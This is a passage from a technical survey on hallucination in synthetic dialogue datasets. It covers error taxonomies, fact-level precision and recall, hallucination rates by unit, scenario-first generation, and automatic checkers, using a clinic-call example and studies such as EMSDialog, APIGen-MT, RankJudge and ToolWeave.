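Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish creativity, which is deliberate, from hallucination, which is usually unintended, but admit a grey zone between the two. A written permission narrows this zone by recording the developer's intent before the model writes anything.

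An omission adds nothing false to the dialogue. If the patient never says how long the cough has lasted, every line may still be correct, but the intended label no longer fits. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes omission among its eleven types of hallucination, for tasks that require a complete account of the source. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues count it separately. Separate counts are more useful to a developer because an omission is repaired by adding a line rather than changing one, as a contradiction would require.

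The distinction between an omission and a contradiction can still be unclear. In the script for one of Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues' examples, the patient's mother had a heart attack at 56. When the doctor asks about heart conditions in the family, the patient replies, "No heart issues." They present this as an omission, but it also contradicts the script.

Finally, suppose the patient has mentioned the penicillin allergy and the nurse says, "Amoxicillin is safe for you." The scenario doesn't specify the nurse's advice, so the model may invent some, but it may not invent dangerous advice. This statement is factually wrong and dangerous because amoxicillin is a penicillin.

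Some errors involve no false or unsupported statement. For example, a patient might truthfully mention a penicillin allergy before the nurse asks, even though the scenario's constraints don't allow it. Liu and colleagues would call this a failure to follow instructions and reserve "hallucination" for wrong claims about the reference world.

### The standard categories

Much of the research literature uses a simpler division, which Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. In one of their examples, the source lists a hotel called the Pickwick with moderate prices. Saying that its prices are high would be an intrinsic hallucination, and saying that it is in San Diego would be an extrinsic one.

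The extrinsic category is too broad for invented conversations because it includes both permitted details, such as the daughter, and unpermitted ones, such as an allergy. Ji and colleagues note that extrinsic statements are not always errors, and that researchers tolerate them more in dialogue than in summaries because a dialogue should also engage the user.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) uses three categories instead. An input-conflicting hallucination conflicts with what the user supplied or requested, a context-conflicting one conflicts with the model's own context, and a fact-conflicting one conflicts with established knowledge. If the scenario is part of the prompt, the errors in the clinic call fit the two systems roughly as follows.

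| In the clinic call | Type | Ji and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient claims only a sulfa allergy | Contradiction of the scenario | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting |
| Patient mentions a daughter | Permitted invention or unsupported statement | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting only if the prompt forbids it |
| Patient never gives the length of the cough | Omission | No category | Input-conflicting if the prompt requires it |
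| Patient lives alone, then has a husband at home | Contradiction of an earlier turn | Intrinsic, if earlier turns count as a source | Context-conflicting |
| Nurse calls amoxicillin safe | False in the world | Extrinsic | Fact-conflicting |

The meaning of "context" varies between projects. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses "context-conflicting" for output that contradicts information the user gave earlier. The difference matters little for a synthetic dialogue, where a model writes both sides.

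Ren and colleagues studied 400 English chats that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. Each chat contained two questions and two answers. Annotators judged every answer and found at least one hallucination in 163 chats, or 40.8 percent. Of the 251 answers with a hallucination, 157 were fact-conflicting, 85 input-conflicting and 9 context-conflicting. The rate was 60 percent for questions about maths and numbers and 14 percent for casual conversation. Nearly half the chats involved one small model, Vicuna-13B, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

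The mix of categories probably differs in synthetic dialogues too. Input-conflicting errors should make up a larger share, because a model that writes the clinic call mainly has to reproduce facts from its prompt, whereas many people ask chatbots about the world. Synthetic consultations are also usually much longer than a chat with two answers, so the model has more of its own text to contradict. Ren and colleagues left out requests for stories because creative text is hard to judge objectively. A scenario removes part of that difficulty because it specifies what is true in the story.

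### Precision and recall over facts

To measure faithfulness, an annotator or a program lists the separate facts that a dialogue states and matches them with the facts the scenario requires. Two measures follow:

precision = matching facts ÷ facts stated

recall = matching facts ÷ facts required

Suppose the developer extends the clinic record to ten required facts. The patient states seven of them correctly. The patient also claims a sulfa allergy instead of the penicillin allergy, adds childhood asthma, which the scenario neither contains nor permits, and never mentions the length of the cough or their smoking habits. The patient states nine facts in total, of which seven match the record, so precision is 7/9, or 78 percent. Recall is 7/10, or 70 percent.

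The wrong allergy lowers both precision and recall because it adds a false fact and leaves a required one unstated. The asthma lowers only precision, and the two omissions lower only recall.

Annotators should not count permitted inventions as stated facts. If the patient also named a daughter, a street and a favourite tea, all with permission, counting them would lower precision to 7/12, or 58 percent, even though the dialogue contained no new errors.

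Neither measure is enough by itself. A patient who states one correct fact and then hangs up has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 10 percent. *MentalHospital* (2026), which simulates psychiatric patients, reports precision and coverage (a measure close to recall) along with a separate hallucination rate. Some of its test questions contain a false premise. In the clinic call, the nurse might ask, "How is your asthma these days?" A patient who answers "Much better" has accepted a fact that isn't in the record. One speaker's error can spread to the other this way, so annotators have to check questions as well as answers.

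### Rates per fact, per turn and per dialogue

The same errors can produce very different hallucination rates, depending on whether they are counted by fact, turn or call. For example, ten clinic calls might each have 20 turns and nine stated facts. If annotators find six hallucinated facts, each in a different turn, with two in each of three calls, then 6.7% of facts, 3% of turns and 30% of calls contain a hallucination.

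| Unit | With a hallucination | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 6 | 90 | 6.7% |
| Turn | 6 | 200 | 3.0% |
| Dialogue | 3 | 10 | 30.0% |

If the six errors fell in six different calls, the rate per dialogue would double to 60 percent and the other two rates would stay the same.

The rate per turn also depends on how many turns contain nothing to check. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), physicians judged that 96.9 percent of a simulated patient's turns agreed with the medical record, but they were instructed to answer "yes" for greetings and filler. If 120 of the 200 turns in the clinic calls were filler, the rate among the remaining 80 would be 7.5 percent instead of 3.

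Long dialogues turn a low rate per turn into a high rate per dialogue. If each turn has a probability *p* of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the probability that a dialogue of *n* turns contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 3 percent, the chance of at least one hallucination is 46 percent in a 20-turn conversation and 70 percent in a 40-turn one. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues found hallucinations in an average of 2.8 percent of turns. Their conversations averaged 52 turns, so a typical one contained about 1.5 turns with hallucinations.

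Errors often cluster within a chat, and the formula then overestimates the share of chats with a hallucination. In the two-answer chats that Ren and colleagues studied, 31.4 percent of answers contained a hallucination. If the hallucinations had been independent, 53 percent of chats would have contained at least one. The actual share was 40.8 percent, because both answers contained a hallucination in 88 of the 163 affected chats.

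*EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the same 43 dialogues, generated from ambulance crews' reports, both by utterance and by fact. An expert judged that the source report supported 99 percent of utterances, including those whose support a reader had to infer, but precision over facts was 91 percent. Recall over facts was 83 percent, so the dialogues left out about a sixth of the facts, which the utterance figure does not show.

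The right unit for a hallucination rate depends on how the rate will be used. A developer who wants to know how many form fields are wrong needs the rate per fact, while one who plans to discard every dialogue with an error needs the rate per dialogue.

### Lies, intended mistakes and false scenarios

Characters sometimes say false things on purpose. For example, the scenario may require a patient whose record lists 20 cigarettes a day to deny smoking. "I've never smoked" then contradicts the record but is what the developer wanted. The definitions can handle this if the scenario stores both the fact and the answer the character will give, so that the annotator can compare the line with the assigned answer.

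In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) script such lies in advance to test how well models diagnose uncooperative patients. One script gives the patient a harmless form of vertigo but has them report slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A patient who honestly denies slurred speech would therefore be an error under this script. A model judge checked 100 dialogues and found that the patients fully showed their assigned behaviour in 94.3 percent of them.

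General instructions are harder to check. *DischargeBench* (2026) sets a patient's memory of their medical history to poor, partial or accurate. If a patient with a poor memory names the wrong drug, an annotator cannot tell whether the character has misremembered or the model has made a mistake. Only a falsehood that the scenario specifies should count as a lie or a lapse of memory. Otherwise a reader could excuse any contradiction as one or the other.

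The label needs care as well. If the form records what the patient reports, the entry for the lying smoker should be "never smoked".

A scenario can also require the assistant to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues' restaurant assistant breaks a rule because the scenario requires it to. If the assistant politely refuses to discuss promotions, it behaves well, but the dialogue departs from its scenario and the label is wrong. A developer who wants to train a monitor for dangerous advice might have the nurse call amoxicillin safe. The line then follows the scenario but is factually false, so the dialogue is suitable for training only with a label that marks the advice as wrong. Contradictions between turns can also be intentional. The patient simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) has a confusion setting that produces inconsistent answers at its high level.

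Paraphrases cause trouble when they change a number. If the scenario specifies a cough of two days, "since the day before yesterday" matches it and "for over a week" contradicts it. "For a few days" is too vague to fill in the form, so the exact value is best treated as omitted. The same goes for a patient of 58 who says "I'm nearly sixty." But a patient who says "I retire in seven years, when I'm sixty-five" has given their age, and an annotator who accepts implied facts should count it. The developer has to decide how much deviation each field allows, because a cough of three days instead of two may not matter, but a dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5 certainly does.

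A dialogue can also be faithful without being factual if the scenario itself is wrong. Ji and colleagues separate faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which they define as agreement with world knowledge. Suppose the scenario lists a penicillin allergy and also tells the nurse to recommend amoxicillin. A dialogue that reproduces both has perfect precision and recall, but its advice could harm a real patient.

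Scenarios based on real documents can also contain errors. Ge and colleagues warn that their dialogues may repeat mistakes from the ambulance reports. Comparing a dialogue with its scenario cannot reveal that the scenario is false, so someone has to check the scenario itself, preferably before a model writes dialogue from it.

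## Automatic checks on scenarios and dialogues

A developer can check a scenario for contradictions before a model writes the dialogue. The developer can then check the dialogue, usually by treating the scenario as true and looking for departures from it. Either check can use a program with fixed rules or a model judge.

| | Fixed rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Is the age a whole number? | Would a patient like this plausibly call about a two-day cough? |
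| Dialogue | Does the word "penicillin" occur in a patient's turn? | Did the patient mention the allergy only because the nurse asked? |

Rule-based checks give the same result every time and take almost no compute, but they can test only hard constraints. A model judge can also test soft constraints, but it makes mistakes, so someone has to measure its error rate.

### Checking the scenario first

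Rejecting a faulty scenario before a model expands it into a dialogue saves the most computation. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) applies this reasoning to synthetic problems with worked solutions. Its method filters out poor items at the problem stage and again partway through the solution, so the model spends fewer tokens on items that would fail anyway.

Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, train assistants to handle customer requests for a shop or an airline by calling software tools. They apply most of their checks to the scenario, which they call a blueprint. It contains the customer's request, the tool calls that would fulfil it, and the answers the customer should receive.

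A program first checks each blueprint's format, then executes its calls in a simulated shop or airline and records the database changes. It also runs the company's policies as unit tests, small programs that each test one requirement. These tests can find an action that is valid alone but forbidden after an earlier one. A committee of model judges then compares the recorded changes with the customer's request and decides by majority vote. If a blueprint fails, the generating model gets a summary of the reasons and revises it, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline.

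With this feedback, 70 percent of blueprints passed, compared with 28 percent without it. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts. If 28 percent is the pass rate for a single attempt, and each new attempt had the same independent chance, 73 percent (1 − 0.72⁴) would pass within four attempts even without feedback. Both figures count blueprints that passed the pipeline's own checks, which is a weaker standard than being correct.

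Prabhakar and colleagues build longer tasks by joining blueprints that have already passed. They rerun the policy tests on each combination because two valid tasks can conflict, for instance when one returns an order and the other cancels it.

Two models then hold the conversation, one as the customer and one as the assistant. A program compares the final database and the assistant's answers with the blueprint, and keeps the dialogue only if they match. About 67 percent of the simulations succeeded. The comparison is a strong test of the outcome, but it can miss false remarks that affect neither the database nor the expected answers.

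### From an ambulance report to a checked dialogue

A consultation has no database to inspect at the end, so a checker has to compare the dialogue with its source. Ge and colleagues do this at every stage of building *EMSDialog*, a set of 4,414 dialogues among ambulance crews, patients and bystanders. Each dialogue is based on a real ambulance report with the private details removed, and the average length is about 114 utterances.

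A program first extracts medical concepts such as symptoms, drugs and procedures from the report. It uses text patterns for the structured fields and a rule-based medical language tool for the crew's free-text notes. It also reads the patient's score on a standard scale of consciousness. A score of 8 or lower means coma, and the crew then examines the patient before anyone asks about medical history.

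A language model then plans the conversation as a series of pairs, each containing a topic and the words from the report that support it. A pair for the clinic call might be "allergies" and "penicillin". A second model call writes a draft from this plan and labels each utterance with a speaker and a topic. The draft can sound unnatural because speakers state facts that a real conversation would show. For example, a medic may declare a patient "oriented to place" instead of asking, "Where are we?" A final model call rewrites such lines.

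Three checkers test the output along the way. The concept checker extracts concepts from the plan or dialogue with the same tool that processed the report, and compares the two lists. It first pairs concepts whose wording is identical. It then turns each remaining concept into an embedding and calculates the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the lists of numbers *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

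The value is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and a pair counts as a match if its value is 0.8 or above. An unmatched concept counts as missing if it comes from the report and as hallucinated if it comes from the dialogue.

The match compares concepts rather than whole statements. If a patient in the clinic call said "My sister is allergic to penicillin", the list of concepts would still contain the allergy and the drug, so the line would pass even though it gives the allergy to the wrong person.

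The topic-flow checker uses a directed graph, which lists the topics that may follow each topic. A small one for the clinic call could be:

| Current topic | Permitted next topics |
|---|---|
| Greeting | Reason for the call |
| Reason for the call | Age, allergies |
| Age | Allergies, advice |
| Allergies | Age, advice |

If the nurse moves straight from the greeting to advice, the check records a transition error, and it counts any topic absent from the graph as hallucinated. The check relies on topic labels that the model assigned to its own utterances, so it can miss topics that are out of order if they are mislabeled.

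The style checker is a model judge that uses examples of dialogues spoken by people and criteria written by an ambulance expert to suggest specific revisions.

The planning and drafting stages repeat until the concept and topic-flow checks find no errors, which took 4.3 rounds on average. The final rewriting stage stops after five rounds even if errors remain.

### What the checks added

Ge and colleagues compared the pipeline with five other methods. All used the same model and reports, so the comparison tests the effect of planning and checking rather than access to a source. The simplest method asked for the dialogue directly. Others added professional rules to that request, or one example dialogue and an instruction to reason step by step. The fifth was *NoteChat*, an earlier system in which several model agents write a medical dialogue from clinical notes.

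A certified ambulance professional reviewed 43 cases, one for each diagnosis. In the table, "human" marks figures based on concepts that people identified in these cases, and "extractor" marks figures computed automatically for the full set. Self-BLEU measures how much the dialogues in a set repeat each other's wording, so a lower score means more varied wording.

| Method | Human precision / recall | Extractor precision / recall | Self-BLEU |
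|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 67.69 / 64.71 | 71.32 / 55.88 | 40.36 |
| Direct prompting with rules | 69.23 / 66.88 | 73.58 / 54.13 | 65.73 |
| Example and reasoning | 68.15 / 66.09 | 75.76 / 58.79 | 40.43 |
| Example, reasoning and rules | 74.91 / 68.56 | 78.23 / 61.77 | 61.59 |
| *NoteChat* | 80.12 / 74.21 | 85.63 / 68.40 | 68.97 |
| Full pipeline | 91.06 / 82.80 | 93.70 / 73.72 | 53.08 |

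The extractor figures are not an independent test, because the same tool serves as the concept checker. Revising a dialogue until it passes that check should raise these figures even if the dialogue gets no better, so the human figures are the ones to rely on. They show almost the same improvement over direct prompting: 23 points in precision and 18 in recall, against 22 and 18 for the extractor. The repair loop therefore seems to have improved the dialogues themselves and not only their scores on the checker.

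The human evaluation figures still come from only 43 dialogues per method. Using one case per diagnosis also gives rare diagnoses as much weight as common ones, although the reports include 547 cases of respiratory distress and 7 of allergic reactions.

The extractor figures should be close to 100 percent if every finished dialogue had passed the concept check. The recall of 73.72 percent suggests that many dialogues still lacked facts. The most likely cause is the five-round limit on rewriting, since making a line more natural can remove a fact that the draft contained.

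The professional also rated the pipeline's order of topics at 4.25 out of 5, against 1.85 for direct prompting, and found 91 percent of its utterances natural, against 45 percent. Two model judges broadly agreed with the professional about the pipeline's naturalness but greatly overrated *NoteChat*'s, accepting 78 percent of its utterances as natural when the professional accepted 35 percent.

Ge and colleagues added the parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. Planning mainly improved the logical structure, by 38.4 percent. Rewriting made the dialogues more natural and varied. The checkers produced the largest gains in factual accuracy, raising precision by 5.7 percent and recall by 15.6 percent, and increased the share of supported utterances by 12.7 percent. A model judge and the extractor produced these results without human ratings, so the size of the factual gains is less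 certain than the size of the overall improvement.

Another test used one checker at a time. The concept checker alone achieved a precision of 94.27 and a recall of 73.17, about the same as all three together. The topic-flow checker alone produced well-ordered dialogues that scored 4.57 out of 5 for structure, but the model judge ranked them lowest overall and found support for only 81 percent of their utterances. Ordering topics sensibly apparently does little to prevent invented facts.

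The dialogues also helped in training. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to predict the diagnosis as a conversation unfolds, and tested it on 60 human dialogues from role-play collections. After training on partial conversations from the pipeline, the model made the right final prediction in 78.9 percent of cases, compared with 72.2 percent after training on directly prompted dialogues. Adding 89 human dialogues to the pipeline's raised accuracy to 83.6 percent. The advantage was less clear for a much smaller model, which reached 69.4 percent with the pipeline's dialogues but 72.5 percent with dialogues from the method that combined an example, reasoning and rules.

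### The checkers' own errors

Ge and colleagues also measured how often their checkers were wrong, which few projects do. They annotated the concepts in the 43 cases by hand and compared their annotations with the tool's output.

| Component | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Concept extractor | 74.26 | 62.29 |
| Planning model, one attempt | 98.41 | 71.68 |
| Concept checker, hallucinated concepts | 81.52 | 86.00 |
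| Concept checker, missing concepts | 83.74 | 85.23 |
| Style checker | 77.02 | not measured |

The extractor misses more than a third of the concepts, and about a quarter of what it extracts is wrong. In a repair loop, a wrong entry may force the writing model to add a phrase that isn't a fact about the patient to the dialogue.

When given the correct concepts, the planning model rarely invented anything in a single attempt, but it left out more than a quarter of those concepts. For this model and task, repairing the plans mostly means restoring missing facts. A checker that looked only for invented content would have found little to correct.

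The concept checker scored well on a test that was easier than real use. Ge and colleagues took the list of concepts that the extractor had found in a report, planted ten false concepts and ten omissions, and asked the checker to find them. The test left out any facts that the extractor had overlooked. If the extractor finds 62 percent of the hallucinated concepts in a dialogue and the checker flags 86 percent of those, together they would catch about 53 percent. This estimate is more realistic than 86 percent, though it is rough because hallucinated concepts may be easier or harder to extract than others.

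About 23 percent of the style checker's critiques were wrong. In over half of these, the rule existed but the dialogue had not broken it. In 27 percent, the dialogue had broken a different rule from the one the checker cited, and in 16 percent, the checker had made the rule up. One invented rule required the dispatcher to give exact scene details and patient demographics in the first turn. A checker that hallucinates rules can make a model rewrite lines that were fine. Nobody knows how many real style problems the checker missed, because measuring this would require a complete list of the problems.

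### Three layers of model judges

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, use a model for all their checks. They build a test for model judges from pairs of conversations about a document. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw planted in one turn, such as the assistant refusing to answer a question that the document answers, and the other should have none. The planted flaw is the intended label, and the checks have to confirm that this label is correct.

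The coherence check runs before the conversations are generated and rejects turn-by-turn plans that cannot work, such as one in which the assistant should fail to clarify an ambiguous question but the user asks only precise ones. The adherence check compares each finished conversation with its plan and requires the intended flaw to appear in the specified turn and nowhere else. In the grounding check, the model splits the assistant's turns into separate factual claims and compares each with the document. It skips the flawed turn, where an unsupported claim may be intentional.

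| Check | Pairs entering | Pairs passing | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1,200 | 1,194 | 99.5% |
| Adherence | 1,194 | 1,031 | 86.3% |
| Grounding | 1,031 | 821 | 79.6% |

Nearly all the plans passed, but the dialogues failed much more often. The plans may have been good, or the check may have been lenient, since it was instructed to flag only genuine conflicts. Grounding was hardest in biomedicine, where 71 percent of the remaining pairs passed, compared with 89 percent in machine learning.

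A person then has to look for errors the three checks missed. Tang and colleagues inspected 120 of the surviving pairs themselves, after excluding those on which all 21 judges under test agreed. They found that 17 pairs, or 14 percent, had a wrong or ambiguous label. Eleven of the 17 involved an assistant that failed to ask for clarification, which is a flaw only if the user's question was ambiguous.

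The 14 percent figure is hard to generalize to the whole set. The main text describes the 120 pairs as a random sample, but the appendix describes the annotators as working through a "candidate noisy slice", where errors would be more common than in the whole set. One annotator checked each pair and could see the intended label, the automatic check results and the judges' verdicts. This information may have made it easier to find faults in suspicious pairs and to accept the others without close scrutiny.

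GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the conversations. Tang and colleagues did not test how using one model for both tasks affected the checks, but they found a related effect among the judges. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 at finding the planted flaws in its own conversations. It fell to seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. A model may therefore detect flaws it planted more easily than flaws another model planted. This is a reason for caution about a checker that shares its writer's assumptions, because both could accept the same misreading of a document.

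### Repair or another attempt

When a dialogue fails a check, the developer can discard it, generate another from the same scenario, or send it back for repair with an explanation of the fault. *FABRIC* (Verma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) repairs dialogues one turn at a time. A program checks the arguments of the assistant's tool calls, and a model judge then accepts the turn, returns it for revision or ends the conversation. Errors that the judge catches immediately cannot spread to later turns. But the loop resubmits a rejected turn until the judge accepts it, so a turn can pass without improving if a later version happens to get past the judge. The paper does not measure how often the judge is right.

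Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, compared repair with plain retries. They generated questions and answers from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia, and planted errors in about a fifth of them. One judge checked each answer against its source passage, and another judged its quality without the source. For an unsupported answer, the repair method diagnosed the fault and changed the settings to address it, for example by providing more of the source. The retry method reran the original prompt up to five times.

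With the largest of the three generating models, repair recovered 72.7 percent of rejected items, compared with 34.6 percent for retries. Repair also caught 89.3 percent of the planted errors, compared with 48.7 percent for retries. With the smallest model, the recovery rates were much closer, at 32.5 percent for repair and 24.9 percent for retries. An item counted as recovered if it passed the same judges that had rejected it, so some repaired answers may still be unsound.

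The two judges rejected largely different items. Of the largest generator's items, 8.5 percent failed only the source check, 36.6 percent failed only the quality check, and 17.8 percent failed both. On a separate set of dialogue responses with known labels, the quality judge passed only 14 to 45 percent of the faithful ones, depending on the judge's size. A developer who filters for general quality can therefore lose most of the faithful data. The source-based judge did much better, but its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.61 out of 1.

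Some planted errors escaped both judges. For the two larger generators, the judges caught 82 to 90 percent of answers that contradicted the source or belonged to the wrong domain, but only 24 to 42 percent of answers with poor instructions.

### What filtering does to the dataset

Some filtering is hard to avoid. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that roughly 20 to 50 percent of the raw output was unusable at some stages until the developers tightened their checks. But filtering also changes the mix of examples in a dataset, because some kinds fail more often than others.

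This effect was large in Tang and colleagues' data. They generated 174 pairs with a disorganised answer, in which the correct facts appear in a confusing order. The adherence check removed 130 of them, and 30 remained after all filtering. Of the 171 pairs with an unnecessary refusal, 140 remained. Disorganised answers fell from 14.5 percent of the pairs to 4.6 percent, while unnecessary refusals rose from 14 to 21 percent.

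Refusals of answerable questions are easy to write and recognise, but it is harder to muddle an answer without changing its facts. The checker found no flaw when the muddling was too mild, while muddling that was too strong tended to remove or distort a fact, which introduced a different flaw.

The same could happen to the clinic data. Suppose the checker rejects 10 of 100 ordinary calls and 60 of 100 calls in which the patient must withhold the allergy until asked. The share of these harder calls falls from 50 to 31 percent, and the data no longer match the developer's planned coverage. Comparing rejection rates across scenario types would reveal the problem, and generating more of the harder calls could restore the balance.

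Without further generation, a filter can only remove examples. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), which generates questions about German law, calls its model reviewer "strictly subtractive". The reviewer cut 31,777 candidates to 23,905, and any variety in the result had to come from the earlier prompts. In Prabhakar and colleagues' pipeline, each task gets up to three attempts, and a task on which the assistant model fails every time never enters the training data, though such tasks may be the very ones needed to train a better assistant.

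*FaithLens* (2025), which trains a detector of unsupported claims, warns that filtering for correct labels can leave too many easy examples. It therefore clusters similar examples and uses the clusters to preserve variety. In *SPARQ* (2025), a study of synthetic reasoning problems, selecting for quality helped on familiar kinds of problem, selecting for diversity helped on unfamiliar ones, and selecting for both worked best at nearly all dataset sizes.

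A quality filter borrowed from another field may select for the wrong traits. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found that standard filters for training text favour structured, knowledge-rich writing and leave social conversation underrepresented. Such a filter might score a dialogue higher when the patient lists symptoms neatly than when the patient hesitates and wanders off the subject.

Keeping every hard example does not solve the problem either, because a model may not distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones. Tang and colleagues found that wrong and ambiguous labels were concentrated among the pairs that most judges got wrong. A small model trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs scored less than half as well as one trained on the same number of the easiest pairs. They removed the hardest 5 percent, which probably included some good examples.

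The benefit of filtering also depends on the generator. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on filtered and unfiltered answers and measured how closely its output matched reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering raised the score by 0.016 when the data came from the smallest generator, but by only 0.003 for the two larger ones, which could be noise. With the largest generator, adding repaired items to the filtered data lowered the score from 0.576 to 0.559. Elaborate filtering may therefore be less worthwhile for general quality when the generator is better, though a score based on matching words would barely change if an answer gave the wrong dose.

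A dataset can still contain errors after filtering. For example, if 100 of 1,000 clinic calls contain an unsupported statement, a checker might catch 54 of them, in line with the rough estimate for the ambulance dialogues, and wrongly reject a tenth of the 900 sound calls. That would leave 856 calls, 46 of them faulty, and reduce the error rate from 10 to 5.4 percent. If the developer ran the same rule-based checker again, it would find no errors, because it cannot detect the remaining 46. Finding them requires a different kind of check. Developers can also use human labels on a sample of the calls to correct a model judge's estimate of the error rate.

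## Does writing the scenario first reduce hallucination?

Checkers remove hallucinations after a model has written them. A scenario should stop the model from writing many of them in the first place. Several projects report results that point this way, but most of them measured something other than hallucination, such as whether a simulated air conditioner ended up at the right temperature. The argument for writing the scenario first has four premises:

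1. The scenario fixes the facts.
2. The model that writes the dialogue uses those facts.
3. A model that words fixed facts has less to invent than one that makes up the facts and the text together.
4. The scenario itself is sound.

Each of these can fail in the clinic call. If the record has no field for fever, the model may invent one. If the model ignores the record, the patient may claim a sulfa allergy that the record doesn't list. A model that has to include ten facts has more chances to make a mistake than one writing a loose chat about a cough. The scenario itself may call for dangerous advice, such as recommending amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy.

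### How much the scenario fixes

The clinic record specifies values, such as an age of 58. Many plans specify much less, including those for three sets of dialogues about assistants that use software tools.

*ToolFlow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to plan what the user will ask for in each turn, such as reserving a meeting room and then changing the reservation. The plan contains only these general requests. Three agents then play the user, the assistant and the tools, and make up the dates, names and room numbers as they write the dialogue.

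*ToolDial* (Shim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) fixes more in advance. A program picks one tool or two compatible ones, along with one of 23 sequences of actions, such as a request followed by a question from the assistant and an answer. GPT-4o then makes up the values, for example a season number of 45 for a query about a sports league, before it writes any dialogue.

*ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala et al., 2026) instead specifies the source of each value in a plan. An assistant hallucinates a value when it fills in one of a tool's inputs, called parameters, with something that neither the user nor an earlier tool supplied. To prevent this, the planner goes through the tool calls in order. If an earlier tool outputs the value that a parameter needs, the plan points to that output. Otherwise the user has to supply the value, either in the original request or after the assistant asks for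 it. The table shows part of the plan for a conversation about a support ticket.

| Tool call | Value needed | Source in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Create a ticket | Customer's ID | User's first request |
| Create a ticket | Description of the problem | User, after the assistant asks |
| Get the ticket's details | Ticket ID | Output of "create a ticket" |
| Search for tickets | Account ID | Output of "get the ticket's details" |

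Separate agents then write the turns, and a memory agent stores every value so that later turns can reuse it. The plan has only a placeholder for the customer's ID, and the agent that plays the user makes up "cust123456789". This is allowed, but an ID that first appeared in the assistant's tool call would be a hallucination because it would have no source.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of whether assistants tell users what they want to hear, expands its plans to between 1,400 and 3,500 characters because a plan with few details can produce a different conversation each time a model acts it out. It also instructs its simulated users not to invent new facts. Even so, a plan fixes only the facts that the developer thought to include.

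### Counting errors in three datasets

Khandelwal and colleagues drew 200 dialogues at random from each of the three datasets and counted how many contained each type of hallucination. The table gives percentages of dialogues, and one dialogue can contain several types.

| Dialogues with | *ToolWeave* | *ToolDial* | *ToolFlow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hallucinated tool name | 0.0 | 30.5 | 5.0 |
| A hallucinated parameter name | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
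| A hallucinated parameter value | 20.0 | 4.5 | 46.5 |
| A hallucination in the assistant's text | 0.0 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| No hallucination | 80.0 | 46.5 | 16.5 |

All three methods plan before they write, so the large gap in the last row does not show the effect of adding a scenario. At most, it reflects the difference between a detailed plan and looser ones. The datasets also differ in other ways. GPT-4o wrote the *ToolDial* dialogues around real tools from an online marketplace. Khandelwal and colleagues had language models invent their tools, and designed them so that the output of one fits the input of another. They also generated the *ToolFlow* dialogues themselves, using GPT-5-mini and the original paper's prompts, so these may differ from the original data.

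A more serious problem is that Khandelwal and colleagues do not say whether people, a model or a program labelled the errors used in the hallucination counts. They do name a model judge for a separate quality rating, but it is GPT-5-mini in the main text and a Llama model in the appendix.

Other annotators reached a different result for one of the datasets, *ToolDial*. Shim and colleagues had three master's students check whether the assistant's responses in 100 dialogues agreed with what the tools had returned. The average score was 0.95 out of 1. Khandelwal and colleagues assessed much the same thing and found errors in the assistant's text in 24.5 percent of dialogues. The two groups may have used different definitions or standards. The 30.5 percent error rate for tool names is also surprising, since the *ToolDial* pipeline picks its tools from a fixed collection before generating any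 dialogue.

The detailed plan did worse than *ToolDial* only on errors in parameter values, with 20 percent against 4.5 percent. One possible reason is that Shim and colleagues fix the values in advance, while Khandelwal and colleagues fix only where the values come from. The model writing the dialogue can then take a value from the right place but copy it wrongly.

Another possible reason is that the *ToolWeave* dialogues contain more values. They average 3.22 tool calls, and Khandelwal and colleagues put the average at 3.6 to 5 parameters per tool. If the assistant filled in every parameter, a dialogue would contain roughly 12 to 16 values. The same calculation for *ToolDial*, with 1.51 calls and 2.4 parameters, gives about 4. The error rate per value could therefore be similar in the two datasets. These estimates are rough because assistants often leave optional parameters empty.

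Some of the values counted as errors may be correct. In Khandelwal and colleagues' example, a user asks to charge $201.40 to a credit card and the assistant enters a payment amount of 20140. That is wrong if the tool expects dollars but correct if it expects cents, as many payment systems do.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested the planner by replacing it, but they measured the accuracy of a model trained on the dialogues and did not count hallucinations. After training on data from the full pipeline, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 19.88 percent of conversations right on a public test of tool use. Removing the pipeline's last stage, which rephrases the user's lines and inserts faulty tool calls for the assistant to recover from, lowered accuracy to 13.62 percent. Also replacing the planner with one like *ToolFlow*'s lowered it to 7.50 percent, so the planner accounts for about half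 of the total drop. The original, detailed planner also produces many more turns in which one tool call depends on another, and training on such turns could explain the higher accuracy even if both datasets contained equally many hallucinations.

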